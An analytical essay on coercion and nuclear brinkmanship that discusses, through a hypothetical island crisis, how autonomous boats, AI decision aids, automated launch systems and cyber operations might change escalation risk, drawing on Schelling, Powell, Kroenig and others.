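# Emerging technologies and the coercive use of escalation risk

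## Coercion, escalation and the technologies involved

Coercion is the use of threats, or of limited harm and the threat of more, to change what another actor does. States and armed groups have practised it with whatever weapons they had, but the modern theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists were thinking mostly about nuclear weapons. Drones, artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations and automated weapons now give coercers new ways to threaten, including new ways to make a crisis dangerous for everyone involved until one side gives way.

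In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states dispute a small island where one of them, the defender, keeps a garrison. The challenger sends sixty uncrewed boats and aircraft to the area. They choose their own routes, stay close to the defender's supply ships and can return fire without human approval. The challenger then announces that the boats and aircraft will stay until the garrison leaves. Neither side has fired a shot, but every supply run now risks a collision or a misread manoeuvre that could start a fight neither government ordered.

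### The parts of a threat

The challenger could instead have landed troops and taken the island. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, called that brute force. Brute force can succeed whatever the target decides, whereas coercion works only if the target chooses to comply. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military officers, traces the difficulty of coercion to this need for the enemy's cooperation, however grudging. Materially weaker states can therefore win. North Vietnam withstood American coercion in the 1960s and eventually made victory require greater sacrifices than the United States would accept.

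Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence means persuading an actor not to take a step, as when the defender warns the challenger against landing on the island. Compellence means persuading an actor to stop, undo or concede something, which is what the challenger is attempting with its boats. According to Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, the two differ in timing and in who must move first. A deterrer makes its threat and waits, whereas a compeller has to start something, set a deadline, and be able to stop when the target complies. The deadline must give the target time to comply without being so distant that the target has no need to. A compeller's demand is also harder to define, because "stay where you are" is clear but "go back" does not specify how far.

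Compliance with a compellent demand is also embarrassingly visible. The Soviet Union could deny ever having wanted to invade Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that people defending what they already have tend to be more determined than people trying to change it, and that a concession can leave the target weaker in the next dispute. The record is consistent with these arguments. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five empirical studies put the success rate of compellence at only about 35 percent.

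A challenger can threaten punishment, by promising to wreck a port on the defender's mainland, or denial, by convincing the defender that no supply ship will get through and that staying on the island is pointless. Either threat needs an assurance that the harm will not come if the target complies. The defender has to believe that the boats will go home once the garrison leaves, and that the challenger will not return next year for another island. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* treats the same requirement as a matter of information, because the victim must know what the coercer wants and may need to hear what the coercer does not want. People who write about frightening weapons often forget the assurance, but the defender has little to gain by leaving if the challenger cannot recall its boats.

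### How a crisis grows

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND Corporation study (Morgan et al., 2008), defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. These lines are subjective, and the two sides may draw them in different places. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

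Inadvertent escalation occurs when an intended act crosses a line that the actor did not see. Deliberate escalation is a choice. In the First World War, for example, Germany used unrestricted submarine warfare to try to cut off Britain's supplies, which helped to bring the United States into the war. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

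Threats can discourage an enemy from escalating deliberately, but they do not prevent it from crossing a line it cannot see or making a navigation error. The remedy for the first problem is to explain where the line is, and the remedy for the second is training and better procedures. The sixty boats could cause escalation in any of these three ways. The challenger might order an attack, the defender might mistake a routine change of formation for the start of one, or a faulty sensor might cause a boat to open fire.

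The best-known model of escalation is the 44-rung ladder in *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, an American strategist who made his name at RAND. A review in the Harvard Crimson (1965) described the climb from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, through six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a state fires everything it has. According to an essay on Kahn in the British magazine Prospect, a large conventional war is rung 12 and "Barely Nuclear War" is rung 15, with almost thirty further ways of using nuclear weapons above that. Kahn wanted to show that a nuclear crisis had stages, and that leaders could stop or back down at each one.

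Critics found Kahn's ladder too neat because it puts every act in a single order, although nobody can say in general whether bombing a city with conventional explosives is worse than using gas on a battlefield. Morgan and colleagues add that "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas states can slide into a bigger war without trying. They prefer the image of crossing a steep ravine face with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn himself devoted a chapter to the metaphor's defects (Kahn 2010, reissued edition). The ladder is still useful for showing that thresholds matter more than the amount of firepower, but it is a poor guide to the island crisis, where the challenger's leverage comes from the risk of unintended escalation.

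### Why deliberate nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose the challenger gives up the boats and instead threatens to destroy the defender's capital unless the defender leaves the island. The defender has a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and mobile missiles on land usually provide this capability, since an attacker cannot count on finding them all. If the challenger carried out its threat, it would lose its own cities over a small island. The defender knows this, so it has good reason to stay.

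Credibility is the degree to which the target believes a threat will be carried out if its condition is met, and here it is close to zero. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a long dispute over whether nuclear threats can ever achieve more than self-defence. The sceptics include Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who combined statistics with case studies and found little evidence that such threats can. Even when the target has no nuclear weapons, the political damage a state would suffer by using its own seems to make the threat less credible. The United States, for example, did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

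Strategists often compare such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the challenger's comes first in each cell.

| | Defender gives way | Defender holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Challenger holds firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the defender is certain that the challenger will hold firm, it gives way, because giving way loses 1 and holding firm loses 100. The same is true for the challenger if it is certain that the defender will hold firm. Two of the four cells are therefore stable, one for each winner, and the contest is over which of these two outcomes both sides come to expect.

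Now suppose the defender is unsure whether the challenger will hold firm, and the probability that it will is *p*. Holding firm gives the defender +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 101*p*. Giving way gives it an average of −*p*. Holding firm is therefore better only when *p* is below 1 in 100. If the island matters ten times as much, so that winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10, the break-even point rises to 1 in 10.

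That break-even point is the defender's resolve, the greatest risk of disaster it will accept before giving way. Credibility is the defender's estimate of *p*. A threat can therefore succeed even if it is very unlikely to be carried out, provided the defender's estimate exceeds its break-even point. The challenger faces a similar calculation, because a disaster would harm it too.

In a game of chicken, a driver can convince the other that they won't swerve by throwing their steering wheel out of the window. Strategists call this tying hands, which means making a threat believable by making it costly or impossible for oneself to back down. It works only if the other driver sees this and can still swerve in time. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires less, since the threatener only creates a risk of disaster that they do not fully control. In both cases, something other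 than a leader's calm decision makes disaster possible, and new technology might play that role.

### What the technologies change

Researchers have sorted these technologies by their effect on a crisis and by their military function. In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) had experts score ten of them for their likely effect on a crisis between Britain and another nuclear power, then used machine learning to group the scores into four clusters: technologies that distort information, compress the time for decisions, thwart a nuclear attack, or illuminate the situation. The experts worried most about distortion, for instance by faked video or false satellite signals. The European Leadership Network's *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* lists hypersonic missiles, robot swarms and AI-powered cyber operations among the technologies that compress decision time. Lonergan (2025),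 in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts military AI by function into intelligence, decision support, weapons and cyber operations.

Neither scheme has a separate category for what a state loses when a system is destroyed or for who takes the blame when something goes wrong, and a coercer cares a great deal about both. Adding them to the questions of who decides, how fast, and what each side can see gives a classification better suited to coercion.

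| Technology | What it is | What it changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Automated launch system | A system that, once switched on, can fire without a further human decision | Who decides |
| AI decision aid | Software that sifts intelligence, models outcomes or recommends actions | Speed, and what leaders think they see |
| Uncrewed system | A vehicle with nobody aboard, remotely piloted or autonomous | What a loss costs, and who takes the blame |
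| Cyber operation | An intrusion into computer networks to spy, disrupt or damage | What each side can see, and who takes the blame |
| Dual-purpose satellite | A satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces | What is lost with it |

An autonomous system selects and carries out some actions without a human ordering each one. Many drones are uncrewed but not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them remotely.

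Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to make nuclear threats more believable because a computer, unlike a leader who thinks about retaliation, will not hesitate to launch unless somebody has programmed it to. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was partly automated but left the last step to an officer in a bunker. Lonergan argues that autonomy may strengthen a threat if its owner can demonstrate it, but if the adversary doubts that anyone can call the machine off, autonomy weakens the assurance that complying will prevent an attack. With AI decision aids, a human still gives the order, but Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, when there have been almost no real nuclear crises from which software could learn.

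A threat of punishment is stronger when the harm would arrive too quickly to block. But that speed can also leave no time to halt the attack after the target has agreed to comply. Trinkunas and Lin argue that time pressure also pushes leaders towards mental shortcuts, which makes their reaction to a threat harder to predict. A coercer who needs a considered concession may therefore not want to rush the target's decision.

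Plentiful sensors, AI to process their data, and accurate conventional missiles might together threaten the mobile launchers and submarines on which second-strike capability depends. A state that feared this might take a conventional threat much more seriously. These technologies could also make the launchers and submarines harder to find, since the side hiding them can feed false data to the side searching. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's suggestion that AI may be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving than at revealing. Nobody has tested either forecast in a war between nuclear powers.

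The risk of escalation depends partly on what an attack destroys. Sinking one of the challenger's uncrewed boats destroys only equipment, whereas sinking a patrol vessel with thirty sailors aboard would put the challenger's government under pressure to retaliate. Governments can therefore risk machines and accept their loss more easily. Disabling a satellite kills no one either, but it can still cause escalation. If the satellite carried both warnings of nuclear attack and battlefield communications, its owner may mistake a strike on its conventional forces for the start of a nuclear attack. This sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces is called entanglement. Morgan and colleagues doubted that American analysts could predict even how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of its satellites.

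Schelling described how a state tests a commitment with a small trespass and, on meeting resistance, pretends it was an accident. He compared this to a driver who nudges the car in his way and blames "an impetuous chauffeur". A state could blame software in the same way, because outsiders cannot inspect it and even the engineers of some AI models struggle to explain a given output. In a cyber operation, the attacker can instead deny any involvement. But a state that denies applying pressure cannot easily attach a demand to it.

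### Danger and advantage

Much of the research on these technologies is about whether they make war by mistake more likely. Favaro's scoring exercise concerns the chance that a crisis will cross the nuclear threshold, and the scholars Trinkunas and Lin brought together are mostly pessimistic about that chance in the short to medium term. For coercion, the important question is instead whether anyone can gain by making war more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz note that researchers have given this question much less attention, at least in work on nuclear automation.

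Trinkunas and Lin retell an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which a bear intruded at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The danger was real, but Washington could not have used it to coerce Moscow, which had no way of seeing it.

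President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba was also dangerous, and the Soviet government could see the risk and end it by giving way. According to Schelling, it had about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision, and the ships could still turn round.

The bear's alarm offered no such choice, and neither would a hidden fault in the software of the sixty boats. Such a fault could start a war without having done anything to make the garrison withdraw. Conversely, the boats might be perfectly safe, with a human approving every shot, and the defender might still withdraw because it can't verify that.

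## How a shared risk of disaster becomes leverage

Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side backs down first. It requires a danger that the target can see and can end by giving way, as in the Cuban crisis of 1962. In 1960 Schelling worked out how such a danger might produce concessions, and he developed the idea in *Arms and Influence*. Most later writers on nuclear crises start from his account, including those who think it is wrong.

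### Schelling's argument

The first of the argument's four premises is the familiar credibility problem, that neither side would choose a nuclear war over a small island.

A state can, however, threaten an opponent by doing things that might lead to nuclear war. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over, so the other has a reason to row. States can create a similar risk by putting forces on alert, fighting a limited war, or ordering pilots to fly dangerously close to foreign aircraft. None of these is a decision to start a nuclear war, but each makes everyone a little less sure of preventing one.

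The third premise is that both sides bear the risk, including the side that creates it. Schelling insisted that the danger must be real, because a government can't make war more likely just by announcing that it is. But a threat to run a small risk of catastrophe is much easier to believe than a threat to cause one for certain, because a government that would never start a nuclear war over an island might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of one.

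The last premise is that the side with less resolve gives way first. If the danger keeps growing until somebody concedes, it will reach one side's limit before the other's.

Schelling imagined a pure case, a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The wheel keeps spinning until the adversary complies, and the owner can't stop it before then. He thought the tactic might be less risky the more automatic the box was, because an adversary who knew the owner couldn't switch it off would gain nothing by waiting to test the owner's nerve. Automated launch systems are the closest anyone has come to building such a box.

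The theory assumes that leaders are reluctant to go on and even more reluctant to back down. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) complains that critics often treat real leaders' reluctance as evidence against the theory. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from his study of the Cuban missile crisis that senior officials believed war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

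### How much risk is worth running

Suppose the defender values the island at 10 and a nuclear war at −1,000. War can break out on any day that both sides are still in the crisis, whereas in the game of chicken disaster came only if both held firm to the end. If the defender holds out through a total risk of war *r* and the challenger then backs down, the defender gets an average of 10(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*. Giving way gets it 0, which is equal to holding out when *r* is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The defender should therefore hold out only if the risk is below that.

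The challenger wants the island more and values it at 20. Its limit is 20/1,020, or about 2%.

Powell's general formula for resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from prevailing, *s* the loss from submitting and *d* the loss from disaster. The example sets *s* at zero. If a humiliating retreat would raise *s* to 10, the defender's limit would double to about 2%, so a coercer who makes retreat humiliating also makes the target harder to move.

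The table shows what each side would get on average by outlasting the other at three levels of risk, compared with 0 for giving way.

| Total risk of war | Defender (prize worth 10) | Challenger (prize worth 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +4.95 | +14.9 |
| 1.5% | −5.15 | +4.7 |
| 3% | −20.3 | −10.6 |

At a 0.5% risk of disaster, both sides would rather hold out, and at 3% neither would. The challenger has the advantage when the risk falls between the two sides' limits, because the defender can't tolerate that much risk and the challenger can.

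If the sixty boats create a 0.1% chance of war each day, the total risk reaches about 1% after ten days and about 2% after twenty. A defender that knows the challenger is willing to stay for twenty days should leave on the first day, because outlasting the challenger would mean running twice the risk that the island is worth to it. If the defender were the more resolved side, the challenger would have no reason to send the boats. Powell shows that even when neither state knows the other's exact limit, as long as both know whose is higher, the less resolved state never escalates and there is no crisis.

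A new technology can make both states less safe without giving either any leverage. Suppose it adds a 3% risk of war that nobody controls, such as a flaw in both sides' warning software that any confrontation might trigger. If that risk remains after the garrison leaves, the defender loses an average of 30 either way and might as well try to keep the island. If the risk would disappear once the garrison left, the defender would rather leave than run it, but the challenger would also rather go home. The defender can therefore wait, because the challenger is again threatening something it would not choose to do.

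Threats that take effect only if the target disobeys are an exception. A challenger that expects obedience doesn't expect to run the risk, so it can threaten a larger one. Schelling worked out the usable range, which depends on the chance that the threat will fail for whatever reason. With the numbers above, a challenger that put the chance of failure at 10% could gain on average by threatening a risk anywhere between 1% and 18%. If it put the chance of failure at 80%, the upper limit would fall to 0.5%, which is too little to move the defender, so no threat would be worth making. The challenger would also have to commit itself in advance, since it would not want to run an 18% risk once the defender had disobeyed.

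The boats don't fit this exception because their threat is compellent, and the danger starts before the defender has time to comply. Schelling compared this to a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants. Anyone using risk to compel therefore needs a risk that is small each day and stops promptly when the target gives in.

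### When neither side knows the other's limit

Governments rarely know each other's limits, or even whose is higher. The challenger may think the island is worth only 3 to the defender, while the defender thinks the same about the challenger. Each expects the other to back down first, so they enter a crisis that at least one of them would have avoided if it had known more. With every day that passes without a concession, each side learns that the other is more determined than it thought, but not that the crisis is safe. Schelling pointed out that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is less dangerous.

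Powell models this as an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both states run the amount of risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the first one quits. A state would not bid at all if it knew it would lose, but if it is unsure, it has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster.

The defender should therefore stop well short of its limit. If it thinks there is an even chance that the challenger will quit, the prize is worth only half as much to it, and the most it should risk is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. Powell's calculations show the same effect. In his example, each state believes there is a 50–50 chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%. He also finds that the risk is highest when it is unclear which state is more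 resolved, and falls as this becomes clearer.

Faster and more dangerous technology need not change these results, according to a finding by the economist Barry Nalebuff that Powell cites. If crises become dangerous more quickly, states drop out sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. Doubling the boats' daily risk would halve the length of the standoff without changing the winner. But the states in the model know how quickly the danger is growing and can leave whenever they like. Two governments that have never seen sixty autonomous boats operate near a warship would have to guess the daily risk, and their guesses could be very different.

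Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, finds that when each state is uncertain about the other, the more resolved state may lose, and a state can even become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows. He calls it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, partly defend that description. They prove that in any pure contest of nerves, whatever the bargaining rules, a more resolved state takes more risk and does better on average. The two results are compatible because Powell's concerns who wins, while Kenkel and Schram's concerns average payoffs, which include how badly a state would suffer in a war.

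### Military power and risk

All these calculations depend only on the danger the boats create, not on whether they can fight. But governments also care a great deal about who would win at sea, and *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) changes the model to allow for this. A challenger that brings more force is more likely to prevail locally, but it also raises the risk of a nuclear war. The challenger therefore has to choose how much force to bring as part of its strategy.

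One of Powell's main results is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Another concerns the stability–instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight at lower levels when all-out nuclear war is very unlikely. In Powell's version, the effect depends on how steeply risk rises with force. When it rises more steeply, very violent conflict becomes less likely and limited conflict more likely. If each extra ship adds a lot of danger, a challenger has good reason to keep its operation small, and a small operation may still be worth starting.

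Kenkel and Schram go further by letting a state's resolve affect how much it loses by using its lesser military options. Their first example is a pure contest of nerves. A defender can choose a cautious response, which carries a 5% risk of war and secures 40% of whatever is in dispute, or a bold one, which carries a 20% risk and secures 75%. If the defender would lose 2 in a war, the cautious response is worth 0.28 on average and the bold one 0.20. If it would lose only 1, the cautious response is worth 0.33 and the bold one 0.40, so the more resolved defender is bolder, as Schelling would expect.

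The second example keeps the same risks and rewards for each response but adds costs in money and effort. The more resolved defender, which would do better in a nuclear war, can also fight at lower cost. Its cautious response costs 0.1 and its bold one 0.4. For the less resolved defender the costs are 0.45 and 0.5, so caution saves it very little. As a result, the more resolved defender chooses the cautious response and the less resolved one takes the 20% risk. An observer who assumed that bold behaviour meant high resolve would misjudge which defender was more resolved.

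The numbers are invented, but some real crises fit this pattern better than they fit the rowing boat example. Kenkel and Schram's main example is Western military aid to Ukraine. The aid carries some risk of a wider war with Russia, but Western governments send weapons because they help Ukraine to fight, not in the hope that Russia will find the risk unbearable. The Berlin airlift of 1948 was also dangerous, but it worked because the aircraft could feed the city. Schram's *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* applies the same idea to peacetime arming, since conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war.

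### Who makes the final choice

Schelling's threats depend on an element of chance outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. Unless launch is automatic, a leader still has to order it, and a rational leader wouldn't. In that case the risk of war should stay close to zero however many accidents happen, so the target has nothing to fear.

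Pauly and McDermott's solution is that leaders are not reliably rational. Fear, anger or humiliation can drive a leader to give an order that no calculation supports, and each side in a crisis knows this about the other. The leader still decides whether to give the order, but emotion makes that decision partly a matter of chance. Pauly and McDermott describe three ways this can happen.

One source of shared risk is accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. A leader can make such accidents more likely by moving forces closer or raising their alert level, but someone still decides how to respond after an accident happens.

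A leader can also lose self-control. He may panic, lash out, or act on a false alarm or a mistaken belief about the enemy's intentions. Lastly, he can lose control of others. A field commander with authority to fire may use it, as Soviet forces did when they shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. In a limited war, the adversary also has a choice to make.

Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff, either of whom might slip and drag the other down. Pauly and McDermott add ledges to the cliff. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, hurt but able to decide whether to climb back up. The main danger is that she is now frightened and furious.

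Pauly and McDermott's criticism of Schelling is a little unfair, since his own list of causes for an unintended war included panic, madness, mischief and misread intentions. But it usefully separates the chance of an incident from the chance that a leader's response leads to nuclear war. If the boats have a 10% chance of killing someone, and there is a 10% chance that a leader would respond to a death in a way that ended in nuclear war, the total risk is 1%. Technology can change the first probability without changing the second. Doubling the number of incidents would double the risk only if leaders reacted to each one as before, and a defender has less to fear from the same boats if the opponent is known to be calm. The theory's weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the second probability. Pauly and McDermott support the theory with historical illustrations and laboratory findings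 about overconfidence and the illusion of control, but this evidence is not nearly enough to predict what a particular leader will do.

Other scholars discussed the argument in a published exchange, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). Hymans compares it with Trachtenberg's work on July 1914, which found that Germany's leaders never lost control of events but gave up trying to prevent war. Joshua Rovner raises the possibility that such threats do very little, neither winning concessions nor causing escalation. Janice Gross Stein observes that when Vladimir Putin made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the United States warned that any use of a tactical nuclear weapon would bring a severe conventional response, but did not give in or make nuclear threats of its own. Pauly and McDermott concede that the net effect of leaving things to chance is unclear,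 and that luck may have played a larger part in Ukraine than people like to admit.

### What the record of nuclear crises shows

If the risk of nuclear war produces leverage, states that can create that risk should get their way more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that they do, except in self-defence. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, sets out the predictions they tested. On one common view, a nuclear arsenal should be most useful against a target that has none, because the target can't threaten to retaliate in kind, and much less useful against another nuclear power.

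Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a different conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann. He examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The result held when he accounted for conventional strength and for the possibility that certain kinds of states are more likely to get into crises. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake does better.

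The resolve formula shows how Kroenig's claim could hold. If superiority would let the defender destroy enough enemy missiles to cut its own losses from 1,000 to 500, its limit would rise from about 1% to about 2%. But this assumes that the leader considers half the losses only half as bad. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* that President Kennedy did not think that way during the Cuban missile crisis. They also accuse supporters of superiority of confusing deterrence with compellence, which call for different weapons and kinds of resolve.

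That confusion explains part of the dispute. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, so Kroenig's winners may include states that successfully deterred a challenge, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann's doubts are about compellence. The two findings could both be true. Kroenig's sample is also small, with only fifty-two pairs of states, some of which come from the same crisis.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, call this debate misleading because neither side deals properly with strategic selection, meaning that states choose when to make threats and when to resist them. In Powell's model, when everyone knows which side is more resolved, the less resolved side gives way before a crisis begins, so a count of crises misses these cases. The crises that do occur are those in which a state misjudged the other's resolve or was unsure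 of it. A low success rate in those crises is compatible with nuclear weapons having a large influence that went unrecorded or no influence at all.

Most of the best-studied crises are also old. A project described in the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* examined the war in Ukraine and five India-Pakistan confrontations, and suggests that nuclear signalling may work differently now than it did in the Cold War.

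### Leverage from a limited success

*Threading the Needle*, an article published in the *Texas National Security Review* in November 2025, reverses Schelling's advice. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by winning a small conventional fight while keeping the risk of escalation low. The target then has to accept the defeat or escalate to reverse it. This shifts the burden of creating danger from the challenger, where Schelling placed it, to the target.

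According to the theory, the challenger needs a way of using force that will succeed within the limits that keep a war small. These limits may cover where the challenger fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses, or how long it takes. The article calls this a "Goldilocks" option. The challenger also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the target can't credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons.

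The article identifies thirteen demands that states made in nuclear crises and backed at least partly by threatening a limited conventional success. Five of the demands worked, and in all five the challenger met both conditions.

Its clearest example is the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India's government let its army, and later its air force, attack them, but forbade both to cross the line. By early July, Indian troops had retaken the most important heights. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help in ending the conflict, and on 4 July Pakistan announced that it would withdraw. Two and a half years later, after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, India mobilised its army in Operation Parakram and demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants and hand over twenty wanted men.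 This time India had no comparable way to win a limited victory, and its attempt to coerce Pakistan failed. The nuclear balance had hardly changed between the two crises, so it can't explain the difference.

But India's demands had changed. In 1999 it wanted soldiers to leave particular hilltops, which it was already taking by force. In the second crisis it wanted Pakistan to give up a long-standing policy and hand over named people, demands that were more humiliating and harder to verify. The outcome at Kargil might therefore owe as much to brute force and a clear demand as to the two conditions. The argument also risks being circular, because it is easier to say that a state had an effective limited option after seeing it succeed.

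The second condition rests mainly on a comparison between Berlin and Cuba. The Soviet Union could have seized West Berlin in 1958–59 or 1961, but its second-strike capability was weak, and its demands failed. In 1962 the United States had a strong second-strike capability, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But the Cuban case fits almost every theory. Shared risk, nuclear superiority and a limited conventional option were all present, so the case can't settle which one moved the Soviet leadership.

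### What precise weapons would do

The disagreement between the theories is most useful when considering a weapon that has not yet featured in a crisis between nuclear powers. Suppose the sixty boats carry AI-guided missiles accurate enough to disable a supply ship's propeller without killing anyone aboard.

In a pure contest of nerves, this accuracy doesn't help the challenger, because it reduces the risk of an unintended killing that put pressure on the garrison. With no such risk, the garrison would be under no pressure. Nalebuff's result implies that halving the daily risk would make the standoff last twice as long but wouldn't change how it ends.

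Accuracy matters much more once military power affects the outcome. More accurate missiles would let the challenger apply more force for the same risk, which weakens Powell's trade-off between force and risk. This reverses his result, making small clashes less likely and large conventional battles more likely. Kenkel and Schram's model also suggests that when extra force adds little danger, states choose among their military options mainly by cost, so the contest starts to favour the side with better and cheaper weapons over the side that cares more. Extra force could instead add more danger if the missiles were also good enough to hunt mobile nuclear launchers, because each additional missile would then look like preparation for a first strike. On Kroenig's view, that ability would also raise the challenger's resolve by reducing what it expected to lose in a nuclear war.

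Pauly and McDermott's theory draws attention to how the targeted leader reacts. A leader may find it easier to forgive a mistaken strike by an inaccurate weapon than by an accurate one, since people tend to assume that an accurate weapon hit its intended target. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States said it was a mistake, but the Chinese government did not believe it. Better guidance may therefore reduce the number of incidents but make each one provoke more anger.

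The challenger would find the most encouragement in conventional options theory. Missiles like these could stop every supply ship without touching the defender's mainland. The defender would then have to either abandon the island or fire the first lethal shot. The software would have to recognise and avoid anything connected with the defender's nuclear forces, and the defender would have to notice the restraint. The defender could respond by dispersing its nuclear weapons early in the crisis and letting local commanders decide when to use them. Even a careful, limited attack might then set off a nuclear launch that the defender's government had not ordered.

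## Handing the threat to a machine

A local commander with authority to launch can still decide not to, as can anyone else at the end of a chain of command. This is why Pauly and McDermott traced nuclear risk to leaders' emotions. They allowed one exception, a doomsday machine built in advance.

A coercer might want such a machine because the consequences of carrying out a threat would not deter it. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls handing the threat to a computer perhaps the most extreme way of tying hands, since a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". In the island crisis, the challenger's threat to destroy the defender's capital was hard to believe. If the challenger connected its missiles to software that would launch them when one more supply ship docked, its leaders would still hate the result, but their reluctance would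 no longer protect the defender.

### What the target has to believe

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but doesn't tell the Americans in time. Field (2019) recalls in *Strangelove redux* Strangelove's point that secrecy defeats the device's whole purpose. The device can't deter a country that doesn't know about it, but that country's attack would still set it off.

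The target must also believe that the machine is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that automation doesn't completely remove human choice, because people still have to design the system, activate it and perhaps choose not to override it. If the target suspects a hidden off switch, the threat again depends on whether a leader would choose nuclear war.

A machine that nobody can switch off is no good for coercion, because the target needs an assurance that complying will keep it safe. That assurance is fairly simple to give in deterrence, since the machine only has to stay inactive unless the target commits the forbidden act. Compellence is harder because software used to force a garrison out must recognise when the garrison has left, and must not mistake a rotation of troops for defiance or an evacuation for reinforcement.

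A machine prone to errors is also a less effective threat. If it is just as likely to fire after the garrison leaves, the defender has no reason to withdraw it, as with the flawed warning software in the earlier example.

### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is the nearest real example. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still launch if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes a dispute over whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

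According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody activated Perimeter, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Field describes three officers in the bunker, who would launch small command rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button.

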